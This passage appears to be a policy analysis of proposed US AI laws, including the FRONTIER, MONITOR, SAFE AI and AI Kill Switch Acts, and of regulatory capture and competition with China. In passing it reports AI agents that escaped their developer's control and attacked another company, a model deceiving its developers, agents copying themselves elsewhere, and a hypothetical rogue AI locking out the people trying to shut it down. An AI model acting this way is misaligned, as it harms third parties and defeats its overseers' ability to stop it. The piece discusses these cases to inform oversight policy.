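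The emergency provision would add the biggest new power. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes bills, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges. Unlike an export-control letter, the order could apply even if no foreigner had access to the model. The July text's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model, so an order could probably stop the 10,000 internal copies in the earlier example.

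But the Secretary would need to find a risk as large as those SB 53 calls catastrophic. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the government would see much more than it could act on. OpenAI would have had to report losing control of its agents, but officials couldn't have suspended its evaluations unless they thought something far worse was about to happen. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would fit the July attack better than an emergency order would.

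The July text has two less obvious gaps. A developer counts as large only if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money, sold nothing and kept every model to itself would therefore never have to publish a framework. The text also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed developers to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, Congress would have to lower it.

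Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill left decisions about releasing dangerous models to their developers. It also objected that the bill would have overridden state laws at once, while the new market for outside assessments would take years to develop. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

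### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing one, and independent organizations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. It would still be a major change, because officials could block a release to American customers without having to identify a foreign recipient, and a company that defied them would be breaking the law.

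A license is also the best way to deal with open-weight models, since officials could examine the weights before anyone downloads them. It would do nothing about models that are already public or that come from abroad. If the approval requirement applies only to releases, the MONITOR Act would also leave the internal-model problem mostly unsolved. However, in September Schiff called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

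The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on internal models. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft on December 2. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face would have to argue much less about whether OpenAI foresaw the attack.

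It is also the only one of the four bills that would clearly let the government control how fast AI is developed. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the resources that go into building frontier models, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A weaker proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

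Limiting inputs such as computing power is probably more practical than limiting capabilities. An evaluator can count the chips used in a training run, but there is no agreed measure of how fast a model's abilities are growing. A company may also discover an important ability only after training. But a limit on computing power would miss improvements from better algorithms, which may arrive faster as AI does more of the research.

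Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, companies wouldn't have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028. Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI has 30 staff and the tests are unfinished. Congress could shorten it by phasing in the requirements, starting with incident reports and access for evaluators, which don't depend on finished safety standards.

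### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut off their advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

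Anthropic showed in June that a company can already switch off a hosted model within hours. The bill would add the authority to order this for domestic safety reasons, and a duty to ensure that a shutdown still works when the model is running thousands of agents across many systems. This would fill part of the gap for criminals and runaway agents, but it wouldn't help with weights that people have downloaded or an agent that has copied itself to somebody else's computer.

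If "capable of" means that capability alone is enough, the department could choose almost any leading model, because many frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe if misused. That would be a serious problem under an administration that had already tried to punish one AI company for its opinions.

Some critics reject the idea of an AI kill switch. The Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed its servers' passwords to lock out the people trying to stop it. A switch that used the same passwords would fail, so a company would need a separate way to cut the power.

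A shutdown mechanism can also be dangerous. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on one model, a hostile government that gained control of its kill switch could disrupt them all at once. The June shutdown caused a milder disruption when security researchers lost a tool they were using to defend networks.

How much danger the switch adds depends on its design. A remote trigger that officials could use directly would create a new target for hackers. Requiring the company's own staff to be able to shut the model down, and to do so when lawfully ordered, would add much less danger because the company already controls the servers. The bill seems closer to this safer design, since the company would have to maintain the ability itself. Officials could also reduce disruption by ordering a company to slow a model down or disable certain functions before shutting it off.

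### Why supporters want a statute

The strongest reason for a new law may be that it would restrain the government as well as empower it. Amodei's June proposal would do both by letting the government block dangerous models while protecting against favoritism. Rozenshtein also called for clear standards and a regular process.

Rasser makes the most detailed proposal of this kind. A new agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. If someone reported an acute threat from a model already in use, the agency would conduct a 72-hour emergency review. It could then issue a temporary order, and would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, a company could go to court, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

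The remedies would also depend on the danger. The agency might require a fix and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, but restrict access to a model with more dangerous abilities until the safeguards improved. It would use emergency orders only for the most serious threats.

Rasser's process might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner, since it would allow 30 days for a written decision and Commerce lifted its order after 18. But the agency could have told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak while most customers kept using the model.

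A 72-hour review sounds rushed, given that companies test their own models for months. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review. Seventy-two hours seems realistic for a jailbreak that somebody can demonstrate, but a claim that a model is deceiving its developers might take weeks to confirm.

Some AI executives have come to prefer rules for commercial reasons. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after the events of June, executives at frontier companies told Politico that the administration's improvised approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Companies can plan for a month-long review, but a sudden worldwide shutdown could cost them almost any amount.

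A new law would provide these protections only if officials couldn't avoid them. If Congress passed Rasser's proposal but left the export rules alone, a commerce secretary who disliked the deadlines and court review could send another letter instead. The Center for American Progress sensibly wants disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever law the government uses.

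### Would the companies capture the regulator?

Vice President JD Vance has suspected that the rules AI companies call for would look like safety measures but protect the companies themselves. David Sacks suspects that the September appeal was motivated by fear of product liability. Both can point to the usual reasons for worrying about capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. AI companies have money, most of the technical experts and much of the information that a new agency would need.

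They can also point to a bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. This criticism comes from a supporter of strong regulation, and it is decent evidence for Vance's suspicion about at least one company.

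The suspicion is much less plausible for the SAFE AI Act, because companies that mainly feared lawsuits wouldn't ask for a bill that makes them liable for what their models do by accident. The July FRONTIER Act is also a poor way to keep small competitors out, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Congress can therefore take the companies' warnings seriously without accepting the laws they draft.

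Rasser argues that the present system is already open to capture, because a report from Amazon, Anthropic's investor and rival, reached a cabinet secretary shortly before the June order. Commerce denies that the report decided the matter, but has kept its own evaluation secret. To protect a new agency from capture, Rasser suggests fixed terms for its leaders, unclassified findings, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, and public funding instead of company fees.

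Fixed terms offer less protection than Rasser hopes. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the agency's leaders for refusing to approve a friendly company's model. Most of the protection would have to come from published reasons and court review, which are both weaker when the evidence is classified. Political pressure of this kind is a real risk of giving the government more power over AI, but it is also a risk under the current arrangement, which gives officials fewer rules to follow.

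### The race with China

Opponents of new rules often argue that these would slow American companies while Chinese developers caught up. Sacks may well be right to doubt that China would join a global agreement. A company in Shanghai wouldn't need CAISI's approval to release a model in its home market, and an American could download its weights the same day.

Rasser is mainly worried about competition with China but still supports a compulsory review. Chinese models are cheaper than American ones and nearly as capable, so a business that fears losing access to an American model could switch to a Chinese one. A predictable review should drive away fewer customers than sudden bans do, and much of it could run alongside the companies' own tests. Rasser thinks that passing the review might help sales abroad. FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, made it easier for federal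 agencies to buy those services because each agency didn't have to start its own review from scratch.

This answer works well for a 30-day review but less well for the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, which could delay American developers by far more than a month. A rival that ignored the limits might end up with the most capable models. Supporters can reply that a lead is worth little if the leader can't control its own models, which the employees quoted by Axios suggest could happen. CAISI could also set loose limits at first and tighten them if China accepted similar ones. But American officials would face the most pressure to relax the limits when Chinese models were catching up, which is also when American companies would have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.
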